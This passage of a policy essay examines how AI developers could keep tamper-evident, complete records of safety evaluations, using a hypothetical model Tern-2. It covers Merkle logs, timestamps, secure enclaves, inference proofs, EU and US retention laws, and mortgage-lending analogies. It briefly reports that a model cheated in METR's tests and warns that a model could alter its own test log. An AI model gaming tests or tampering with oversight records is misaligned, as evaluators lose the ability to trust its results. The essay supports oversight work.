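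An outsider also needs to know that the developer has only added to the log as it grew. Suppose she received the root 62 when the log had four transcripts and the root 46 when it had eight. The developer gives her one more hash, 80. She computes 3 × 62 + 7 × 80 = 746, keeps the last two digits, and gets 46, so she knows that the first four transcripts are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach want an untrusted log-keeper to prove on demand that a given entry is still present and that today's log is consistent with the log auditors saw earlier.

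### Timestamps and outside copies

The example depends on the outsider having the right root. If the developer holds the only copy of the root, it can alter a transcript, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. So the developer should give a copy of each root to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator.

To get a trusted timestamp, the developer sends a document's hash, but not the document itself, to a timestamping service, which attaches the time and signs the two together. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, collects its log entries into Merkle trees and has the roots stamped under RFC 3161, an internet standard for timestamps. Its preferred version uses "qualified" timestamps from approved European providers, which EU law presumes to be reliable unless someone shows otherwise. A stamp from March on Tern-2's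 test plan would be much better evidence that the plan existed by then than the date on the file.

The root of a large tree reveals practically nothing about the records, but the hash of a short record can reveal what was recorded. Someone who has the hash of "Warning score: 60 percent" can hash the same sentence with every number from 0 to 100 and look for the match. The usual defence is to add a long random string to the record before hashing it, and to reveal the string only to those who check the record.

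A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. Tern-2's developer could timestamp three plans in March, with warning scores of 50, 60 and 70 percent, and in July produce whichever one suited it. The outsider therefore needs to know how many plans the developer filed for Tern-2 and which one counts.

### Certificate Transparency

The web already relies on Merkle trees in a system called Certificate Transparency. A browser checks that it has reached a bank's real site by looking at a certificate that a certification authority has issued for that site. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate to an impostor. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that the bank can notice one it never asked for. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

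*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, which serves as a receipt. Anyone with the receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the tree, and if the log can't provide it, the receipt is evidence against the log. The logs help people find bad certificates but don't prevent them, and browsers and authorities decide how to respond.

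A dishonest log operator can also show different trees to different people. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem to other mechanisms and treat each log as a trusted third party. An AI developer could do the same thing by giving one root to a regulator and a different one to METR. The regulator and METR would discover the mismatch as soon as they compared roots, so they should compare them routinely, or the developer should have to publish its roots.

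Certificate Transparency is meant to have browsers reject certificates that are not in a log, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log everything they issue. An AI developer, by contrast, has a reason to leave an alarming test run out of the log, because a record of it could harm the developer. A regulator could refuse to consider any reassuring result that isn't in the log, but alarming ones could still be missing.

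### Write-once storage, separation and access logs

Hashes can show that a transcript has changed, but they can't restore the original. Write-once storage, which American brokers have long known from the securities regulator's Rule 17a-4, is designed to prevent a record from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. Much of it is ordinary disks with software that enforces the restriction, so an administrator with full rights and physical access may be able to get round it. Crosby and Wallach object that such products are secure only if they work correctly. A developer can reasonably use both hashes and write-once storage, because the storage preserves the original and the lodged root shows whether the storage worked.

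The next precaution is to keep the people who run the tests from editing the logs. Tern-2's evaluation team should be able to add entries but not change them. A different team should manage the storage, and nobody whose bonus depends on the July release should have administrator rights over it.

The model under test should also be kept separate from its log. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, and a model that can run commands on the machine that holds its log might alter the log too. It is safer for software outside the test environment to record each step and send the record to a separate machine, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted.

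Crosby and Wallach assume that a log-keeper may turn dishonest at an unknown time, and aim to protect the entries made before then. The protection depends on how often the developer lodges a root. If the developer lodges one weekly, an intruder can rewrite up to a week of entries undetected. Lodging one hourly reduces that to an hour and adds a few kilobytes of data a week.

The developer should also log who reads the records. If members of the training team opened the 200 biology questions in April, Tern-2 may have been trained on them, and its score would be less informative. If someone looked at interim scores the day before revising the warning score, the interim scores may have influenced the revision. Administrators are the most able to hide their own access, so they shouldn't control the access log.

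### False entries and missing runs

A log can preserve a record that is wrong. If the biologist had not caught the error in Tern-2's grading, the hashes would have preserved an incorrect score of 57 percent. A dishonest employee could also log an invented transcript, and it would pass every check described so far.

Missing records are a bigger problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal" because the system protects the events it records but can't ensure that every event reaches it. *Mandato* says an auditor can verify completeness, but its chain and stamped roots can only show that nobody has removed an entry since it was added.

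A developer can make a dangerous model look safe by leaving out test runs, even if every entry in the record is true. Suppose each run has a 95 percent chance of showing that the model is dangerous and a 5 percent chance of falsely suggesting that it is safe. In 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one falsely reassuring result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The developer could then put only that run in the file.

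| Runs | Chance of at least one falsely reassuring result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Runs that put the same questions to the same checkpoint tend to agree, so the real figure for 20 plain repeats would be lower. But a team that also varies the prompts, time limits and checkpoint gets closer to 20 independent tries. A team can also choose its result without intending to deceive anyone, by fixing "bugs" until the result looks right and then stopping.

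A reader can correct for this only if she knows how many runs there were. For example, keeping the overall chance of a false reassurance at 5 percent over 20 runs requires limiting the chance in each run to about 0.26 percent.

Registering the test in advance helps if the plan is specific. Tern-2's March plan should state how many final runs the team will do, which checkpoint it will use, and how it will combine the results. Once the plan is filed outside the company, the team can't quietly do five final runs and report only the best. But it could still do 20 unregistered trial runs first and register the setup that gave the most reassuring score.

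Numbering every run would expose some unreported ones. A system outside the evaluation team's control would assign each number before the model receives its first question, and crashed or abandoned runs would keep theirs. If the reported run is number 23 and the file has logs for only 21 of the first 23 runs, an outsider can ask for the other two. This fails if staff can start a test without a number, so the server that hosts the model should reject any request that lacks one.

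Computing records offer a check on the log that doesn't depend on the evaluation team. Suppose each of the 2,000 attempts in Tern-2's biology test uses 1,000 tokens, so a complete run uses 2 million. If the log lists one run that month but the usage records show that the low-refusal variant processed 10 million tokens, the other 8 million would be enough for four more complete runs. The developer should have to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause, such as other tests.

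The reconciliation needs usage records for each job and each model version. A monthly bill is not detailed enough, because the charge for two million tokens would be too small to notice in the bill for training a frontier model. A developer that owns its data centre may not even receive an outside bill. Low-refusal variants are a good place to start because hardly anyone has a reason to run one except to test it.

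More ambitiously, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves an AI computing cluster. The proposal is intended for use under national laws and possible international agreements. In an assessment, an inspector could ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a logged job. The usage records would still be needed, because this check might miss a test whose questions and answers never left the cluster.

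### Tests inside secure hardware

With ordinary logs, a reader has to trust that the transcripts came from Tern-2. Researchers have tried to remove the need for that trust by running the test inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the machine's operator can't look into or alter. The chip measures the software that starts in the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. The signed measurement is called an attestation.

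*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in an enclave. The auditor encrypts the test code and questions and sends them to the enclave, and the developer does the same with its model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. Its attestation links the hashes of the model, the test and the result, and goes into a public log.

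The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers compressed to 4 bits per number so that it would fit. The enclaves had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, which compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. Using the enclave roughly doubles that figure.

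At those rates, Tern-2's 2 million tokens would cost only $116 but take almost 13 days, and those figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that a model learns in training). Schnabl and colleagues expect the cost overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with built-in security features. They noted in 2025 that the technology did not yet work across several GPUs, which large models need.

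The method moves trust to the company that makes the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation ties a developer to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several vendors' hardware, so that a reader can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the model harder to keep confidential, because one broken enclave is enough to leak it.

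*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines an enclave with a Merkle log and a trusted timestamp. An outsider can then check that the signature leads back to the chip's maker, that the enclave loaded the approved model and instructions, that nobody changed the input or the output, and that the timestamp is older than the dispute. The paper is about grant applications, but these checks carry over almost directly to safety assessments. However, an outsider could make all of them for one run of Tern-2's test without learning about the other 19 runs.

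### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use zero-knowledge proofs to show which model produced an answer, without requiring trust in a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works as a fingerprint of the model. It can then prove mathematically that this model gave a certain answer to a certain question, and anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

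South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of zkSNARK proofs for evaluations. Their largest language model was nanoGPT, a small copy of GPT-2, and it needed a separate proof for every token. They also pointed out that a developer could run its tests at normal speed and later prove only the answers that someone challenges, as long as it had kept the inputs, the outputs and the model.

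Proofs have become much faster since then, although the reported measurements come from different hardware and cover different things:

| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens |
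| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which offers an alternative that needs much less computation. This method commits to the whole computation in a Merkle tree in under 6 milliseconds and then opens randomly chosen parts for checking, which gives a weaker guarantee. The VerInf time is Anthropic's measurement, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

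Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype of provable inference for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in November 2026. Maverick, one such model, uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second, and the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally.

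A developer that spends months on an assessment could easily do this for a test like Tern-2's. If the model were similar to Maverick, proving 2 million tokens would take about five hours on one GPU. The 2,000 proofs would fill 38 gigabytes, and checking them would take a little over nine hours.

FlashProve's other limits are more serious. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far too few for a test in which an agent works on a coding problem for hours. It also requires the model to pick its answer without randomness, so ten attempts at the same question would all produce the same answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that FlashProve proves only one token of the reply by default. That could be enough for a multiple-choice question but not for an explanation of a laboratory protocol, which needs FlashProve's optional, looser check of every token.

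The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Developers normally run their models with floating-point numbers, which round differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. A developer would have to run its assessment on the whole-number version and then show that this version is as capable as the one it sells.

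Solberg's Sable removes some of these limits. It covers a whole reply, including the random choices, and has proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Tern-2's biology test alone would require 2,000 proofs. The whole-number version of the model also loses some accuracy, and agrees with the original's top choice at only 86 percent of positions.

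Song tries to prove the floating-point computation itself by spot-checking it. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass, though stricter settings are available that require more resources. Song designed the system to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but a safety assessment would probably need the stricter settings. Song reports that one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time, so this approach is at an earlier stage.

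Such proofs may be most useful for showing which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that this looks feasible with current methods and would let an auditor confirm that outsiders had tested the same version. Tern-2 would fail this check for a legitimate reason, because the version its developer tested and the one it released have different fingerprints. A proof could show which version produced each result, but not whether results from the tested version apply to the released one.

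No frontier developer appears close to using these proofs in its assessments. Anthropic labels the FlashProve code an unmaintained research artifact, according to Ticong. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, finds no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory. Proving a short multiple-choice test on a whole-number copy of a model looks possible now, but proving a long agent test on a frontier model as its developer runs it would take a system that nobody has yet demonstrated.

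## What AI laws require developers to document and keep

Hashes and timestamps protect only the records a developer keeps. As of late 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York clearly require a developer to keep its test transcripts, which make up most of an assessment file. The EU's rules come closest, while the two American laws mainly govern what a developer publishes. Lawmakers in both states had earlier passed stronger bills that would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

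### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American ones. The company must write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which for an ordinary general-purpose model include details of its architecture, size, licence and training data, and of the computing power and energy used to develop it.

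Companies that build the model into their own products also receive some of this information, and the public gets a summary of the training content, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *Transparency, copyright, security*. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they meet certain conditions and pose no systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and document that work. It must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and track and report serious incidents. Annex XI requires the developer to describe its evaluation methods, criteria and results in detail.

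A few pages on Tern-2's biology test would probably satisfy Annex XI if they explained how the developer ran and scored the test and gave the result of 63 percent. But Annex XI does not mention transcripts or require proof that the developer set the warning score in March.

Article 53 sets no retention period, but Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the developer places the model on the market. This rule applies to American developers whether or not they sign the code of practice.

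### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these articles into more specific commitments. Signing is optional, and Crowell & Moring point out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that it doesn't prove compliance with the Act. By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act and must find another way to show that it does.

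#### The Model Documentation Form

The code's Transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form* that developers can use for the general part of Annex XI. The form covers licensing, technical specifications, uses, datasets, computing and energy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Each item has boxes that show who may receive it. Companies that build on the model should get their items without asking. Regulators get theirs only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose. The form would help a later reader identify Tern-2 and find out how the developer built it, but the safety tests belong in the other chapter.

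The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, requires developers to update the form when the model changes and to keep old versions until ten years after they placed the model on the market. A developer that replaces a version nine years after release has to keep the old one for only one more year. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. If Tern-2 stays on sale for three years, the draft would have required its developer to keep old versions until 13 years after release instead of ten.

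The chapter also commits signatories to control the documentation for quality and integrity and to protect it from "unintended alterations", which would include a corrupted disk or a careless overwrite. It has no specific measure, such as depositing a hash of the records with an outside party, against someone deliberately changing a score.

#### The Model Report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, matters much more for assessments. It sets out a Model Report that each signatory sends to the AI Office by the time it places a model with systemic risk on the market. This is the separate report that OpenAI writes for legal purposes.

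The report has to justify the release, explain how the developer reached the decision, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It describes the safeguards and their limits, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. For the evaluations, it gives the methods, the scoring, and the steps testers took to draw out the model's abilities. It also compares scores with human performance and between model versions. Tern-2's developer would probably have to explain the difference between checkpoints 41 and 47, which its system card left out.

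It is less clear whether the report must include the first score of 57 percent. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. A developer could argue that a score from a faulty grader isn't relevant, but a sceptical regulator would reply that it needs the faulty score to judge the correction.

The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few for a test like Tern-2's, in which the grader wrongly rejected at least 120 of 2,000 answers, or 6 percent. Five random transcripts would have had about a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.94⁵) of including at least one of those answers, and 50 would have had about a 95 percent chance. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample later, but the developer can only supply one if it still has the transcripts, and the chapter sets no period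 for keeping them.

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions, and must keep it confidential. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends its reasons for release immediately. The public may get a summary, with sensitive material removed, but only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

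A developer has to update the report when something seriously undermines its justification for the release, for instance if the model gains new tools or causes a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. Each update has a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why. The AI Office therefore has its own dated copies, and a developer that later rewrote its justification for releasing Tern-2 would have to explain why its copy differed from the Office's.

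#### Measure 10.1

Measure 10.1 of the same chapter requires a developer to have detailed descriptions ready in case the AI Office asks for more information. These must cover the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems (as far as the developer knows), the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. The developer must keep this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market.

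A separate paragraph covers the processes and "key decisions" in the risk assessment, and the developer's reasons for choosing particular methods. Developers must keep track of this information, but can leave it scattered across their systems and compile it only when the AI Office asks. The paragraph sets no retention period, and the ten-year rule, which comes before it, seems to apply only to the detailed descriptions. Tern-2's two-page release memo records a key decision, so it falls under this paragraph. The Model Report would contain the official reasons for release, but the developer might keep the memo and any note of dissent only for as long as it thought it needed them to prove that it had followed the code.

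Another problem is that the ten-year period never starts, and no Model Report is due, if a developer decides not to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The code is therefore least clear about the records of models that a developer considered too risky to release.

Incident records have a separate retention period of at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. Samwald and colleagues argue for collecting information early because, by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the evidence that could explain it may be scattered, lost or overwritten. The same reasoning applies to test transcripts. If someone used Tern-2 to make a pathogen four years after its release, investigators would want to know which laboratory questions it had answered in testing, and they couldn't learn that from a description of the test.

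### California

#### SB 1047

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of such models (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, 2024).

Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, roughly equivalent to a safety framework. The protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and keep the unredacted one, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available plus five years. The state's Attorney General could have seen the unredacted copy on request.

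The bill would also have required developers to record which tests they used to assess the model and the results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep these records for the same period. For Tern-2, that would mean keeping the questions, prompts, settings and scoring rules as well as the results. It might not mean keeping the 2,000 transcripts, since someone can repeat a procedure without the original answers. The bill didn't require developers to keep the tested checkpoint. And developers only had to make these records "as and when reasonably possible", which a company in a hurry could have used as an excuse for not making them.

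From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it kept the protocol. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement listing the materials they had reviewed. If something went wrong with Tern-2, that list would help show what the executive had known. Developers would have had to keep employees' internal reports of safety violations for seven years.

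Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

#### SB 53

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the 10²⁶-operation threshold but drops the cost test. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

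A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models, but record-keeping isn't one of them. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. A smaller developer of a frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

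Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They could cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which needs no transparency report unless outsiders can use it.

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a required document to describe and justify the redaction, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. It has no general duty to keep test records. Suppose Tern-2's system card printed one of the 200 biology questions and blacked out two sentences. The developer would have to keep those two sentences but, on a plain reading, not the other 199 questions, because they never appeared in the card. A developer can therefore avoid the retention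 rule by summarising its tests so briefly that there is nothing to redact.

The statute doesn't state when the five years begin. The date of publication is the natural choice, but a developer could argue for the date it created the information. If Tern-2's developer wrote the two sentences in March and published the card in July, counting from creation would end the period four months earlier. For a question the developer had used for several years, most of the five years might have passed before publication.

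SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's clause that gave the Attorney General unredacted documents on request. Its penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, apply to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make misleading statements, fail to report incidents, or violate their own frameworks. The penalty clause doesn't list failure to retain information.

The penalty for breaking a framework could still make some promises to keep records enforceable. If a large developer promised in its framework for Tern-2 to keep every transcript for three years but deleted them after one year, it could owe a penalty. A developer that had made no such promise could delete them without breaking this law, so California has in effect let each company decide whether it must keep its test records. A company's lawyers may advise it not to make that commitment.

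The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk creates a weaker incentive to keep records. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which good records help to prove. But a developer whose records would show that it knew a statement was misleading has a reason to delete them before anyone asks for them.

### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its record-keeping rules resembled those in SB 1047, with almost the same wording on test records. According to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), it applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for training. They would have had to keep replicable test records and the unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed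 and for five years afterward.

In that version, "deployed" included the developer's own use of a model, except for activities such as training and evaluation. A developer that used a model only internally would therefore still have had to keep the test records.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the whole article with one modelled on SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

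| Duty | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test records that others could use to repeat the tests | Deployment plus five years | Dropped |
| Keep the unredacted protocol or framework | Deployment plus five years, with dated revisions | Redacted information only, for five years |
| Show the state the unredacted protocol on request | Yes, except where federal law requires redactions | Dropped |
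| Review the protocol or framework every year | Yes | Yes |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes, with a narrower definition |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | Yes | Yes, except for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, for large developers |
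| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duties that remain after the amendment mostly concern publication and incidents. Under the June text, the state could have fined a developer for deleting its test records, because the penalties applied to any breach of the main section. Neither the amended penalty clause nor California's lists failure to retain redacted information.

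The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York went further on rulemaking by letting a new office in its Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to specify when the five years begin. It is less clear whether it could bring back the duty to keep test records, because the Act mentions reporting and publication but not retention, and lawmakers had just removed that duty.

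### The laws compared

The table covers the main duties for a large developer that releases a frontier model.

| Law | Who is covered | What is public | What government receives in confidence | What the developer keeps, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force, code voluntary) | Models with systemic risk on the EU market | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and Model Report where necessary | Framework, Model Report and, on request, further documentation | Descriptions of the model, tests, results and safeguards, for ten years from placing on the market; incident records for five years |
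| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and some modified models | Redacted protocol and audit report | Compliance statements; unredacted protocol and audit report on request | Protocol, audit report and replicable test records, while the model is available plus five years |
| SB 53 (in force) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most of the heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework and transparency report | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Information redacted from published documents, for five years from an unstated date |
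| RAISE Act, June 2025 (replaced) | Developers with a frontier model and over $100 million in total computing costs | Redacted protocol | Incident reports; unredacted protocol on request | Protocol and replicable test records, while the model is deployed plus five years |
| RAISE Act, amended (from January 2027) | As in SB 53, for models with a link to New York | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

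If Tern-2 were on sale for three years, SB 1047 would have required its developer to keep the test records until eight years after release, while the EU's period is ten years. For a model on sale for more than five years, SB 1047's period would have been longer. But the kind of record matters more than how long it is kept. A developer can comply with the EU's rule by keeping a good description of the biology test for ten years, but a reader who suspects that the description is wrong would learn more from the prompts, questions and results, even if they were kept for only two.

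A company that sells in all of these places will probably build one system around the strictest rules, which are currently the EU's. An American regulator wouldn't automatically benefit, because the European documents go to the AI Office in confidence.

### Does this produce paperwork instead of safety?

A developer could complete every document in the table for a model that is still dangerous. Writing the documents might take staff away from testing the model, and a company worried about penalties for misleading statements may write vaguely to avoid saying anything false.

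The cost part of this objection is weak for the companies that bear most of the duties. If compliance takes ten people at $400,000 a year each, it costs $4 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a company that just reaches the American threshold of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Small and medium-sized signatories of the EU's code can send less detailed Model Reports. Developers also do much of the writing already, and both states accept a system card as the transparency report. Storing the records of a test like Tern-2's costs almost nothing, because 2 million tokens are roughly 8 megabytes of text, although long agent tests and saved checkpoints take up much more space.

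The revenue threshold leaves a gap. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on training but had no product to sell would escape most of the duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, unless its affiliates' revenue put it over the threshold. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have covered it fully. A threshold based on training costs fits the risk better, because a model's abilities don't depend on its developer's revenue.

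The laws also limit paperwork by letting developers choose their own thresholds and methods and then summarise what they did. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither state's law requires specific tests, which leaves it unclear how much testing is enough. The EU's code is more demanding. Signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations and may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

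There is a reasonable case for this freedom. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective policies. For example, a 2024 rule that required a particular multiple-choice biology test might by now require a test that every new model passes. SB 53, which has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, therefore lets companies design their risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government a role in checking their claims.

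Letting developers choose their tests weakens the paperwork objection on cost but strengthens it on safety, because a developer that tests very little can publish an accurate summary of its testing. The summary may still help, because competitors, journalists and regulators can see how little the developer tested. But to tell whether the summary is wrong, they need records to check it against, and the American laws don't require the developer to keep them.

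Keeping test records would have added less paperwork than most of the duties that the states now impose. Tern-2's team had to create its questions, prompts and scores to run the test, so under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act its main extra task would have been to organise and keep them. The states now require frameworks and quarterly summaries, which developers have to write from scratch.

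## What lenders and banks must record about credit decisions and models

American mortgage lenders have long had a duty similar to the one California and New York dropped. A lender that refuses a mortgage must keep the documents it based the refusal on, give the applicant its reasons, and usually record the decision in a register that it submits to the government. Bank regulators have also expected banks to document the statistical models they use for such decisions.

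### One refused mortgage

In a hypothetical case governed by real rules, Dana Reyes applies for a mortgage on 3 March 2025, and the lender refuses her on 20 March. In October 2026, a government examiner picks her case to find out why the lender refused her and whether it would have refused a similar applicant of another race.

The examiner starts with the register that Regulation C requires most mortgage lenders to keep. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists what each entry contains. Reyes's entry has an identifier that leads to her file, the date and outcome, her race, her income, and her debt-to-income ratio. It also has her credit score and the name and version of the scoring model that produced it. The main reason listed for the refusal is her debt-to-income ratio.

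The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep the application, any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the refusal letter and the stated reasons. The lender must keep these records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, so it must keep Reyes's file until 20 April 2027. For business loans the period is generally 12 months. The regulation also includes a legal hold, which requires a lender that knows it is under investigation or has been sued under the act to keep the file until the matter ends.

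The letter had to reach Reyes within 30 days of her completed application and either give specific reasons or tell her how to get them. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The CFPB accepts several ways of picking them. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the lender's scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 305:

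| Factor | Reyes | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 95 | 120 | 150 |
| Debt relative to income | 60 | 100 | 110 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 230 | 310 | 360 |

Reyes's biggest shortfall is debt (40 points) when she is compared with people near the pass mark, and payment history (55 points) when she is compared with all applicants. A lender that listed only the biggest shortfall would therefore give her a different reason under each method, while a lender that listed the two biggest would give her the same two reasons. To check the letter, the examiner needs to know which method the lender used and what the averages were.

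She also needs the scorecard. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* lets a lender that decides mechanically keep only the information it entered into its system, instead of the whole application. That information is enough to recompute Reyes's 230 points only with the same version of the scorecard. Regulation B's list of records doesn't include scorecards, so the examiner may have to look for it in the bank's model documentation.

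Finally, the examiner compares Reyes with people who got loans, who might include a man with a slightly worse debt ratio. For most mortgages, Regulation Z requires lenders to check that the borrower can repay and to keep the evidence for three years after the loan closes. If the lender relied on a W-2, an employer's annual statement of a worker's pay, the CFPB's *§ 1026.25 Record retention* requires it to be able to reproduce the W-2, not just the income figure. The examiner can then use the W-2 to check the man's income.

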